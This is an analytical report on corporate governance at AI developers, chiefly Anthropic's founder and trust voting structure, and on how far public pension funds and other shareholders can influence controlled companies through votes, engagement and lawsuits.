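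| Changes to the Class T share | Special conditions; before the listing, the trust and large majorities of several classes |
| Changes to the trust agreement | Under the 2023 design, the trustees with stockholders, or a large majority of stockholders alone; the present rule is unclear |

Neither the founders nor the trust can run Anthropic alone, because the founders can't remove the trust's directors and the trust has no vote on a merger. Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger or a charter change before stockholders vote on it, so each side can block either one. Anthropic told investors that the arrangement could make an unwanted merger, a takeover bid or an attempt to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

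The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, replacing any of its own who refused, and those directors would need a majority of the board. If all seven seats were full and all four trust directors agreed, they would have a bare majority.

The founders' Class F stock reduced outside stockholders' power more than the trust's. The first draft already gave the trust control of most of the board. Without Class F, holders of Class A would have decided the other three seats and every shareholder proposal, so an outside candidate could have won a seat and a proposal on AI safety could have passed. Before the listing, existing investors also had their own seat, held by Yasmin Razavi. General votes now decide all three seats outside the trust's control, so she or any successor needs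 the founders' support.

Public holders could still win a separate class vote on a charter change that harms Class A, because the Class F share does not count in that vote. SpaceX's public shareholders have no such vote. The class vote can stop the controllers from making the public's shares worse, but investors cannot use it to demand anything new, such as more model testing.

The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue the directors over how they balance profit with the mission. Shareholders now need to hold $2 million of stock to sue, down from 2% of the shares, or about $28 billion.

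### What a 1% holding gives a fund

A public fund that bought 1% of Anthropic's Class A stock would have about 0.5% of the general votes, because Class A has 49.9% of them. It would have no votes on the four trust seats. Its economic stake would be slightly below 1% of the company, because Class N holders also share in the profits. At a company value of $1.4 trillion, the holding would cost up to $13 billion.

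The same percentage of SpaceX's Class A stock has only about 0.1% of the votes. But the difference has no practical effect while Musk at SpaceX and Founder LLC at Anthropic each vote as a bloc. Anthropic warned, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The fund's 0.5% of the votes will also shrink as Class N holders sell. If Class N made up a quarter of the equity and all of it became Class A, the fund's share of Class A would fall from 1% to 0.75%, and its share of the votes from 0.5% to about 0.37%, even if the fund sold nothing.

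The founders have votes of their own besides the Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, 1.70 billion in total. The size of the Public Benefit Fund implies that Anthropic has about 16.9 billion shares with economic rights, of which at most 16.1 billion can be Class A. On these figures, each founder has about 1.5% of Class A and 0.75% of the general votes, and the seven together have 10.6% of Class A and 5.3% of the general votes. Adding the Class F share gives

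50.1% + 5.3% = 55.4%.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The Class A total includes Amazon's and Google's shares, which are Class N, so the founders' true percentage is probably higher. But the founders' figures include some options and unvested stock that may not carry votes yet, and some shares that Dario Amodei only votes on behalf of others. The founders can vote their own shares as they like, since the rules for the Class F share do not cover those shares.

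If the founders all opposed a shareholder proposal and everyone voted, reported support could not exceed about 45%. A reported 15% would then mean that 34% of outside votes (15/44.6) were in favor. The Class F share carries its full voting weight however many investors vote, so the ceiling would be lower at normal turnout. If Rule 14a-8 survives, a proposal at Anthropic would need about 11% outside support at full turnout, and more at normal turnout, to reach the 5% required to return to the ballot after its first vote.

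### How the founders vote their share, and when it ends

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, although some decisions need more. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four members can therefore direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes. Four founders own roughly 6% of the equity, but they would have the same power if they owned none. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

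If no majority forms, the founders' share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, the founders' share casts 60% of its votes in favour, and the total is 0.6 × 49.9 + 0.6 × 50.1 = 60%. For that vote, Anthropic works like a company with one vote per share. The rule also depends on a quorum.

Outside investors are unlikely to see this happen often. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so a deadlock requires an abstention, a vacancy or a decision that needs more than a simple majority. A deadlock will become more likely if a founder leaves, because six members can split evenly.

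The founders' extra votes have no fixed end date. They begin to run out only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that after another 450 days, the company takes the share back without payment. The two periods total 540 days, or about 18 months. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

Until then, the number of people needed to control the vote falls as founders leave. It is four with today's seven members but would be two with three, so two of the current members could control the vote in the 2040s.

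Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide the general votes, including those on the three seats outside the trust's control. But KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. If each group contained one of the three seats, Class A holders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors, unless they had cause to remove one earlier. The trust would still choose a majority of the board. Investors who want a more responsive board will therefore gain little from the founders' departure unless the trust's power ends too.

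### The limits on the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic weakened the trust's control over its fourth board seat. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who analysed OpenAI's charter with Reiter, told The Irish Times that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. The newspaper does not name the committee, but the most likely candidate is the nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

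Without that seat, the trust would have only three undisputed appointees on the seven-member board, the same number as the directors the founders elect. If the committee and its allies kept the seat empty, the board could split evenly. If they filled it with a director closer to management, the trust could no longer count on a majority to dismiss the chief executive or delay a model. How much power the trust has lost depends on what is needed to overrule it besides the committee, and Fried's remark does not make that clear.

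Daniela Amodei can sit on Anthropic's nominating committee because Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its requirement that independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic is a controlled company because the trust has the right to elect most of its board. The trust exists partly as an independent check on management, but its control of the board also allows a founder to help choose directors. Anthropic uses the exemption less than SpaceX does. Most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees.

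Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to owe their seats to the trust. KSL does not mention this committee having the power to halt a release, as the equivalent committee at the OpenAI Foundation does.

The trustees' backgrounds limit what they can judge for themselves. In October 2026 one of the five seats was vacant. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair for these four, although Anthropic listed AI safety first among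 the trustees' fields in 2023. They can request information and take advice, but they will often have to rely on the company's own experts to assess how dangerous a model is.

### Did the failsafe survive the listing?

Published accounts of the prospectus do not settle what majority, if any, could now change the trust without the trustees' consent, or whether Founder LLC's 50.1% would count towards that majority.

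Some power to override the trust probably survived. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would give Class E an obvious purpose, because the employees' special votes would matter most in a decision where the public's votes alone could not exclude the founders. Libnanews reports only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment.

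The exact threshold matters less than whether the founders' shares are counted. The table uses 75% as an illustration because it is the only figure available for the old rule. It also uses an estimate that the founders own 10.6% of Class A, and it excludes Class E.

| Does the Class F share count? | Support the founders need from other Class A votes | Can other holders act without the founders? |
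|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44% | No, they have less than 45% of the votes |
| No | 72% | Yes, with 84% of their votes |

If the founders' share counts, they now have the most control over the failsafe, which lawyers described in 2023 as protection for stockholders. Nobody could use it without the founders, who would need fewer than half of the other votes. If their share does not count, investors at large still control the failsafe, and the founders would need the support of a broad majority of them to use it.

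If the trust's right to elect directors ended while the Class F share remained, the seats would presumably go to a general vote, and Founder LLC would then elect the whole board. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who is not bound by the mission. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in that case. But those provisions leave directors wide discretion, and whoever elected them could pick candidates based on how they were likely to use it.

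Anyone who owns or is thinking of buying Anthropic stock could check the final charter and the trust agreement for the threshold, the classes that count towards it, and any requirement for the trustees' consent.

### What the company, its critics and investors say

Anthropic defends the founders' share by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes this from the filing, along with a warning that the company may make decisions that conflict with investors' short, medium or long-term financial interests. The claim has some basis, since the founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI together. But it is about these seven people in particular, and the structure gives outside shareholders no way to act if they disagree or if the founders behave differently once the company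 is worth more than a trillion dollars.

Fried thinks the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. The trust can still elect at least three directors whom the founders cannot remove, which no outside body can do at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. Fried's reading is reasonable if the founders would find it hard to overrule the fourth appointment and to use the failsafe, but too generous if both turned out to be easy.

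The Council of Institutional Investors, which wrote to SpaceX before its listing to object to Musk's control, has been milder about Anthropic. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told The Irish Times that it would "wait and see", although he added that the founders are ultimately accountable to themselves. That is true of the general votes, but the trust also has power over the board, which may be why the council treated the two companies differently.

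Buyers of the stock paid less attention to governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few asked about it. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner at the investment firm 1789 Capital, thought the governance structure could puzzle investors but that they would have to own the company anyway, and that the only question was the price.

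The founders' timing also makes it hard to bring the kind of lawsuit that stopped Facebook's plan for non-voting shares. Anthropic created and disclosed the Class F share before public investors bought any stock, so they cannot easily claim that it took votes from them. The Legal 500 contrasts this with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose founders are now defending a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery because they tried to add such control seven years after listing.

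## How many votes could public funds bring to bear?

Six public investors are the obvious core of any coalition: Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), CalPERS, the California teachers' fund CalSTRS, and the pension funds of New York State and New York City. Together they probably have about 1.2% of the votes at each of Alphabet and Meta. At Microsoft, which has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, they have about 3%.

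### What the largest funds own

Norway's fund is the biggest of the six, with assets of $2.3 trillion. *Norway wealth fund posts record $184 billion profit in first half* (Fouche, 2026) reports that it owns on average 1.5% of all the world's listed companies. On 30 June 2026 it held 1.28% of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, 1.27% of Microsoft and 1.17% of Alphabet. It also disclosed for the first time a 0.05% stake in SpaceX, worth $1.22 billion. MarketBeat's *Norges Bank Invests $22.15 Billion in Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) puts the fund's share of Meta at 1.33% at the end of 2025.

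*Norges Bank 13F holdings* (agent402, 2026), which reproduces an SEC filing, lists 140.6 million Amazon shares, about 1.3% of the roughly 10.7 billion outstanding. These filings cover all of Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, and give somewhat higher figures than the fund's own list. For Microsoft, the filing implies a 1.38% stake, compared with 1.27% on the fund's list.

CalPERS is the largest American public pension fund, but its stakes are less than a quarter the size of Norway's. Equibles' *California Public Employees Retirement System* (2026) lists its holdings on 31 March 2026, including 21.9 million shares in Microsoft, 21.8 million in Amazon and 68.3 million in Nvidia. The table converts the share counts into percentages, using the totals given earlier for Alphabet and Meta.

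| Company | Norway, economic stake | Norway, voting power | CalPERS, economic stake | CalPERS, voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1.17% | 0.57% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Meta | 1.33% | 0.60% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| SpaceX | 0.05% | 0.01% | not listed in March | not listed in March |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | 1.27% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Amazon | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Nvidia | 1.28% | 1.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% |

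The founders' ten-vote shares explain the whole gap between a fund's stake and its votes at Meta, but only part of it at Alphabet, where funds that track an index also buy Class C stock, which has no votes. At the end of 2025, according to Arkolith's *Norges Bank 13F holdings*, Norges Bank had $30.5 billion of Alphabet's Class A shares and $18.1 billion of Class C, so 37% of its Alphabet holding by value had no votes. HoldingsIntel's *California Public Employees Retirement System* shows a higher proportion at CalPERS, with 15.4 million Class A shares and 12.3 million Class C.

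A fund could fix this part of the problem on its own by swapping its Class C shares for Class A. Its economic stake would stay much the same, and it would pay the price difference between the classes plus trading costs. If Norway's fund held its whole 1.17% in Class A, it would have about 1.0% of Alphabet's votes instead of 0.57%, which is still far too few to win a vote.

CalSTRS and the two New York funds are each smaller than CalPERS. Levine and colleagues wrote in their May letter to SpaceX that virtually all public pension funds have large passive holdings indexed to the broad American market, so these three probably own the same companies in similar proportions. Assuming each owns as much as CalPERS gives a generous estimate of their votes.

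The estimate for Japan's fund is rougher. According to GPIF's *Annual report summary 2025* (2026), the fund had ¥74.4 trillion of foreign shares at the end of March 2026, or about $480 billion at 155 yen to the dollar. That is well under a third of what Norway's fund has in equities. A guess that it owns 0.5% of each publicly traded class of stock is fairly generous, even allowing for a heavier weighting towards American companies.

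### Who casts the votes

GPIF doesn't vote these shares itself. Its *Stewardship Activities Report 2025 2026* (2026) explains that it invests in equities only through outside asset managers, and that it expects them to hold discussions with companies and gives them discretion over the portfolios. Two managers can therefore vote opposite ways on the same proposal. A coalition that wanted Japan's votes would have to persuade each manager separately, or persuade GPIF to change its instructions to all of them.

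CalPERS has also given up some votes by investing through index funds, whose managers normally vote the shares inside them. HoldingsIntel's *California Public Employees Retirement System* (2026) shows that on 30 June 2026 two funds tracking the S&P 500, one run by Vanguard and the other by BlackRock, made up 18.3% of its reported American holdings, or about $32 billion. Part of that money is in Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta, but the CalPERS figures in the table leave out these indirect holdings.

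Norway's fund casts its own votes, but it lends some shares to other investors for a fee, and the borrower gets the vote unless the fund recalls the shares in time. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026) reports 1,373 billion kroner of equities on loan at the end of June, about 8% of the total. Norges Bank Investment Management warns on its voting pages that lending can make the number of votes it casts "significantly different" from its published holding.

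The funds would also have to agree on what to vote for. Norges Bank Investment Management publishes its votes, and at Meta's 2026 meeting it supported proposals for one vote per share, separate vote results for each class of stock, and a data protection assessment of AI chatbots. It opposed the proposal on the use of outside data in AI because it saw no significant gaps in how Meta managed or reported the risk. It also voted to re-elect Zuckerberg.

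Its written policy is to reject any proposal that seems to impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods, targets or unrealistic deadlines. A resolution asking a developer to hold back a model until it passed a named safety test would probably conflict with that policy, while a request for a report might well satisfy it. So the fund with the most votes to contribute would probably reject the kind of proposal that would constrain a developer most.

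Only one of the world's 200 largest asset owners explicitly addresses AI in its investment beliefs, the document that sets out the principles behind a fund's decisions, according to *CalPERS, NY pensions challenge SpaceX's 'unfireable' CEO provision ahead of mammoth IPO*.

### Stakes bought before the listings

Some public funds bought into AI developers while they were private, when an investor can still bargain over terms. According to Traders Union's *North Carolina pension fund favors AI investments over SpaceX IPO*, North Carolina's pension system put $40 million into OpenAI and committed $250 million to Anthropic, and the Anthropic stake was worth more than $600 million by the time SpaceX was preparing to list. The OpenAI investment is about 0.005% of the company at its spring valuation. Even if the Anthropic stake had doubled since then, it would be about 0.1% of the company at the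 offer price.

Sovereign funds have taken part in much larger rounds. Anthropic's funding announcements list GIC and Temasek, Singapore's two state investors, and the Qatar Investment Authority among its backers. GIC co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 that valued the company at $380 billion. A fund that supplied a tenth of that round would have got 0.8% of Anthropic, before dilution from later stock sales. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investor, is expected to buy into OpenAI's current round. It and the Qatari fund also invested in xAI. SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in stock, so their stakes became shares in SpaceX, where Musk has 82.3% of the votes.

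The companies' announcements give the size of each round but not what each sovereign fund paid, and neither the companies nor the funds have disclosed any special right over governance or safety. A fund could have negotiated private rights to information, but outsiders could not judge how useful they were.

The largest known public-fund stake in SpaceX belongs to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which first invested in 2019. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *A 2019 SpaceX bet just powered a pension fund* put the stake at $8.7 billion in mid-2026, while the same publication's *A US$60 million stake in SpaceX balloons to US$2 billion* cites a newspaper estimate nearer $7 billion. At the higher figure, the plan had roughly 0.4% of SpaceX's equity, and about 0.07% of the votes if its shares are all Class A. The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which invests for Canada's federal employees,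 had 100,000 shares on 30 June, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *A federal pension giant joins the SpaceX cap table after record debut*.

Pension money has also reached SpaceX through venture funds, whose managers control the votes. Liberman's *Pensions in Space* notes that Valor Equity Partners manages money for CalPERS, CalSTRS and New York pension systems. Valor's founder is Antonio Gracias, the SpaceX director whose funds own about 3.8% of the company. Public pension funds therefore own part of one of the few blocks of SpaceX stock large enough to bring a derivative suit, but Gracias, whose firm does business with SpaceX, would decide whether to sue.

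### The coalition at each developer

The next table adds up the six funds' votes. It uses the estimates above for CalSTRS, the New York funds and Japan's fund. SpaceX and Anthropic listed too recently for index funds to have built full positions, so for those two the table shows the votes the six would have if they eventually owned 3% of the Class A stock, as they do at Meta. The outside shareholders in the last column include employees and corporate partners with votes.

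| Company | Controller's voting power | Combined votes of the six funds | Votes if every outside shareholder joined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, 52.7% | 1.2% | 47.3% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 60.8% | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, 82.3% | 0.35% | 17.7% |
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints every director | None on appointing directors | None on appointing directors; two-thirds of them could remove a third of the board each year |
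| Anthropic, general votes | Founder LLC, 50.1%, or up to about 60% with the founders' own shares | 1.5% | 40% to 49.9% |
| Anthropic, the trust's four directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects them | None | None |
| Microsoft | No controller | 3.0% | 100% |
| Amazon | No controller | 2.6% | 100% |

The 60% for Anthropic is higher than the 55.4% calculated earlier because share counts published after the offering imply fewer Class A shares. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that Amazon's 1.92 billion non-voting shares are 14.7% of the company's stock, which puts the total near 13 billion. Subtracting the non-voting shares of Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund leaves about 8.5 billion Class A shares, and the founders' 1.7 billion would be a fifth of those. That gives the founders about 10% of the general votes on top of the 50.1%. The true figure is probably a little lower, since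 the 1.7 billion includes options and unvested stock that may not carry votes yet.

Public funds cannot win a vote at any of the controlled companies even if every other outside shareholder votes with them, as the last column shows. This matters more than the funds' small percentages, and it would hold even if the estimates for the smaller funds were wrong by a factor of five.

Alphabet is the only one of these companies where a single person could change the result. If Brin sided with the outside shareholders, his 25.3% of the votes would leave them needing another 24.7%, or about 52% of the outside votes. If Page did so instead, they would need about 48%. Public funds could make a difference in a vote that close, but only after one founder had broken with the other. At Anthropic, the equivalent event is a deadlock in Founder LLC, which makes the founders' share follow the Class A vote.

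### Can funds win at Microsoft and Amazon?

Microsoft owns about 23% of OpenAI, and Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and has committed $50 billion to OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon both have one vote per share. Amazon's largest shareholder, its founder Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of the company. A shareholder proposal can therefore pass at either company if enough investors vote for it.

So far they have not wanted it. The results below come from Microsoft (2025), which published the vote count from its 5 December 2025 meeting, and from PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*.

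| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2025 | Data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% |
| Microsoft 2025 | Human rights due diligence | 26.3% |
| Microsoft 2025 | Oversight of data use in AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Microsoft 2025 | Censorship risks in generative AI | 0.7% |
| Amazon 2025 | Oversight of data use in AI | 10.8% |

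The text in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* shows that the proposal on data use was nearly the same as the one put to Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders. Outside support was 38% at Alphabet and 33% at Meta, but only 13% at Microsoft and 11% at Amazon. Excluding Bezos's shares would raise the Amazon figure only to about 12%.

One explanation is that investors worry more about personal data at companies that depend on advertising. Another is that voting against management has fewer consequences for investors when the founders have already settled the outcome, so some do it as a protest. Investors don't give reasons on their ballots, and both explanations may be partly right. But if the second one is, the outside support at Alphabet and Meta overstates how many investors would vote the same way when their votes could decide the outcome.

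The two proposals with the most support at Microsoft concerned how customers use its technology, and followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, according to GeekWire. The due diligence proposal got 1.34 billion of the 5.08 billion votes cast for or against. To pass, it needed about 1.2 billion opposing votes to switch, equal to 16% of all Microsoft's shares. The six public funds together hold about 220 million shares. If all six had voted no, switching their votes would have raised support from 26% to about 31%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the funds probably voted yes.

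Large asset managers have far more votes than public funds. Vanguard owned 9.66% of Microsoft at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Vanguard Group Inc. Has $347.21 Billion Stake in Microsoft Corporation $MSFT*, more than three times the six funds' combined stake. If all of Vanguard's shares had switched from no to yes, support would have reached about 40%. A campaign at Microsoft would have to win over Vanguard and at least one other manager of similar size. Public funds would contribute mainly by persuading these managers, and pension funds that are their clients have some standing to do so.

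Under the SEC's current rule, a proposal that wins 25% of the vote can return to the ballot however often shareholders have already rejected it. The due diligence proposal has passed that mark. Reaching 25% is much harder at Alphabet than at a company without a controller, because the founders' votes count towards the total.

That proposal returns at Microsoft's next meeting, on 8 December 2026. The new version asks for a report on how well Microsoft detects misuse of its AI and cloud products by customers such as armed forces. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that a Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders filed it, and that together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, nearly four times what the filers held the year before. That is only about 0.01% of the company. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists the other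 three shareholder proposals, on climate, on data activities in conflict regions, and on separating the roles of chair and chief executive. None is about the safety of the models themselves.

Microsoft has also agreed to keep its current eligibility thresholds for shareholder proposals for another year, whatever the SEC decides. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that the company agreed at the request of Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that made the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. A public fund that wanted a vote on AI safety in 2027 would therefore have a more certain route to the ballot at Microsoft than at most companies.

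It has become harder for shareholders to get proposals onto Amazon's ballot. In 2025 they rejected a proposal on board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, as GeekWire reported. In 2026 Amazon left several proposals off the ballot, and a group of investors campaigned against the directors they held responsible, including Patricia Stonesifer, a director since 1997. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) sets out their case. According to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* (2026), every director won a majority and every shareholder proposal failed. Proposals are declining elsewhere too, and Norges Bank Investment Management's *GPFG half-year results 2026* (2026) shows a 50% drop in those on sustainability.

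### What a win would change at OpenAI and Anthropic

Even if Microsoft's shareholders passed a proposal asking the company to press OpenAI for more safety testing before each release, the proposal would be advisory, and the board could decline to act on it. Shareholders could then vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. This threat is more serious at Microsoft, where a nominee needs a majority of the votes cast, than at a company where an unopposed nominee can win with a single vote. But in 2025, Microsoft's least popular nominee still got 91.5%.

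Even if Microsoft's board were willing, its 23% stake would give it few rights at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints every director. Microsoft can vote on removing directors, but it has only about 30% of the votes and would need two-thirds. The stakes that Amazon and Nvidia bought in the spring would bring the total to about 42%, assuming both pay their commitments in full.

The same votes are more useful for defence. Blocking a removal takes just over a third of the votes outside the Foundation, and Microsoft and Amazon together have about 37%. If other investors tried to remove an OpenAI director for holding up a profitable model, these two could stop them. Public funds that had won commitments from both boards could therefore protect a cautious director at OpenAI. This power is narrow, but it is the only result of the indirect route that works through votes.

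Unlike most public funds, Microsoft also owns enough of OpenAI to sue over how the directors balance profit with other interests. But such a case would be hard to win because the directors have wide legal discretion, and suing could damage Microsoft's commercial relationship with OpenAI.

Contracts probably offer more leverage than votes or lawsuits. Microsoft decides which OpenAI models go into its products, and it could insist on seeing safety test results first. But its incentives work against this, because it bears about 23 cents of every dollar of value that OpenAI loses through delay. Public funds have the same conflict on a smaller scale. Through Microsoft alone, Norway's fund has an indirect interest of about 0.29% in OpenAI, worth some $2.5 billion at the spring valuation. That is twice the value of its stake in SpaceX, but it gives the fund no vote at OpenAI.

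Public funds have even less voting leverage over Anthropic through its corporate investors. Amazon's stake is entirely in Class N shares, which have no general vote, so even a unanimous vote by Amazon's shareholders would add no votes at Anthropic. Google's 13.7% stake is in the same class, and Google's founders control its parent company anyway. Microsoft and Nvidia bought non-voting Anthropic stock in the private placement that accompanied the listing.

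Amazon's shares would gain votes if Amazon sold them to an unaffiliated buyer. But even if public funds bought all 1.92 billion of them, for about $159 billion at the offer price, the funds would have only about 9% of the general votes. The founders could still outvote them, and the funds would have no say over the trust's four seats.

Amazon's remaining influence is commercial. Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services, and Amazon could in theory attach conditions to what it supplies or to the models it resells. But Anthropic disclosed total purchase commitments and leases of about $901 billion, so Amazon's share is around 12%. Anthropic could shift some of its business to competitors if Amazon demanded too much.

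A win would matter much more for what Microsoft and Amazon do themselves. Both sell AI systems and computing power to governments and companies, and their boards can change the terms of those sales without asking OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust. The due diligence proposal, for example, concerns Microsoft's own sales. If it passed and the board accepted it, Microsoft would have to report on whether its checks catch military customers who misuse its AI, including any OpenAI models it sells them.

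## Do outvoted shareholders ever change what a controlled company does?

Outvoted shareholders sometimes do, though seldom by voting. The clearest successes at controlled technology companies have come from lawsuits and from investors who withheld money a founder needed. Advisory votes and private talks work better at companies without a controller, where shareholders can replace the directors.

### Advisory votes

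Boards often act on advisory proposals that win a majority. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010), in *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders*, studied governance proposals that won majority votes at American companies between 1997 and 2004. The proportion that boards carried out almost doubled over those years. Outside directors whose boards complied were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats.

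A company where 80% of shareholders back a proposal probably differs in many ways from one where 20% do, so comparing them doesn't show much about what the vote itself changed. Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2012), in *The Vote Is Cast*, instead compared governance proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed. They found that share prices rose more after a narrow pass, and estimated that adopting one such proposal added 2.8% to a company's value.

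Both studies are about proposals that won a majority of all the votes cast. No proposal can do that at Meta or SpaceX if the founder votes against it, and the founder's votes also keep directors who ignore the result from being voted out. Researchers have paid much less attention to how boards at controlled companies respond to outside support, and the individual cases are discouraging. Alphabet's outside shareholders voted almost unanimously for one vote per share in 2025 and again in 2026, but the founders kept their extra votes.

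The board usually answers a shareholder proposal in writing, explaining in the proxy statement why it opposes the request. Alphabet's figure of 350 adversarial testing exercises comes from such an answer. The gain is modest, and the company chooses what to disclose.

### Private talks

The best-known study of shareholder engagement is *Active Ownership* by Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015). It uses the internal records of a large institutional investor that made 2,152 attempts to change 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Each attempt was a series of letters, calls and meetings about one environmental, social or governance issue. The investor succeeded in 18% of them, typically after two or three contacts over about a year and a half.

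In the year after the investor first contacted them, companies that made the requested change had share returns about 7% higher than those of comparable companies. When an attempt failed, the shares did about as well as their peers. The investor therefore lost little by trying, but the study does not prove that the requests caused the gains. The investor chose which companies to approach, and a well-run company may be both more willing to agree and more likely to do well anyway. Success was more likely at companies that had a reputation to protect and the means to make changes. The large AI developers have both.

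*Coordinated Engagements*, a later paper by the same three researchers, examined campaigns in which many investors approached a company together. These worked best when one or two investors led with the others' support, and when the leader came from the company's own country. This suggests that a coalition on AI would do better led by CalPERS or a New York fund than by Norway's fund, although Norway's owns far more shares.

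Norway's fund may also influence companies without meeting them. *The Systemic Governance Influence of Universal Owners*, by Aguilera, Bermejo, Capapé and colleagues, found that companies in the fund's portfolio moved towards its expectations on corporate governance after it published them in 2012. Publishing a standard costs far less than holding thousands of meetings, so a fund could also publish expectations on AI testing or incident reporting.

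None of these studies examines controlled companies separately, and there is reason to expect shareholder requests to succeed less often at such companies. Directors respond to a large shareholder's polite requests partly because it may later vote against them. A founder with most of the votes can ignore that possibility and will agree only if the argument is persuasive or the publicity unpleasant.

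The largest asset managers have also become more cautious. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that investors with more than 5% of a company could lose the right to use a short disclosure form if they tied their votes on directors to specific demands. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies. The public funds discussed here own far less than 5% of any AI developer, so they can still tell a company what they want and how they will vote if they don't get it.

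### Lawsuits

Outvoted shareholders have changed more at Alphabet and Meta through lawsuits, where a controller's votes carry no weight, than through ballots. In 2020 Alphabet settled claims that its directors had mishandled sexual misconduct by executives, promising to spend $310 million over ten years on diversity programmes and to limit severance pay for people under investigation.

In 2025 Alphabet settled another case, led by two Michigan pension funds, that accused its directors of failing to prevent breaches of competition law. The company agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The Risk and Compliance Committee it set up that October matches that description. Alphabet later cited the committee as a reason to reject the shareholder proposal on AI oversight, so the pension funds' lawsuit probably did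 more for board oversight of AI at Alphabet than any AI proposal has.

Meta's directors and executives settled a case over user privacy in July 2025, on the second day of trial, for $190 million. CalSTRS was among the plaintiffs.

These suits are a limited way to make AI safer. Shareholders generally have to show that directors breached their duties and harmed the company, so the harm has usually already happened. The Michigan funds also had years of work by government competition lawyers to build on. At SpaceX, the 3% ownership rule would stop nearly every fund from bringing such a suit.

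### Meta and child safety, from the first proposal to the settlement

The fullest test of shareholder pressure over safety at a controlled company is the campaign on child safety at Meta. In 2020, investors working with Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy firm, put a proposal on child sexual exploitation on the ballot because they worried that Meta's plans to encrypt messages would hide abuse. Later, broader versions asked the board to set targets and publish yearly figures showing whether harm to children was falling.

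The proposal won about 18% of all votes in 2024. If Zuckerberg's side cast roughly 69% of the votes, as it did in 2026, the proposal won close to 60% of the outside vote, far more than any AI proposal has received at Meta. The board opposed it every time, arguing that Meta already had many safety tools for teenagers and parents and published figures on how it enforced its rules.

Shareholders also sued. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers, and Meta's shares fell. Ohio's attorney general then sued on behalf of the state's public employees' pension fund, seeking damages for investors and claiming that Meta had misled them. In 2023 several pension and investment funds, including Rhode Island's, sued the directors in Delaware, claiming that they had ignored evidence of child exploitation and trafficking on Meta's platforms. A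 suit like the Delaware one can return money to the company and sometimes change its governance, but neither kind of suit is designed to decide how Instagram works.

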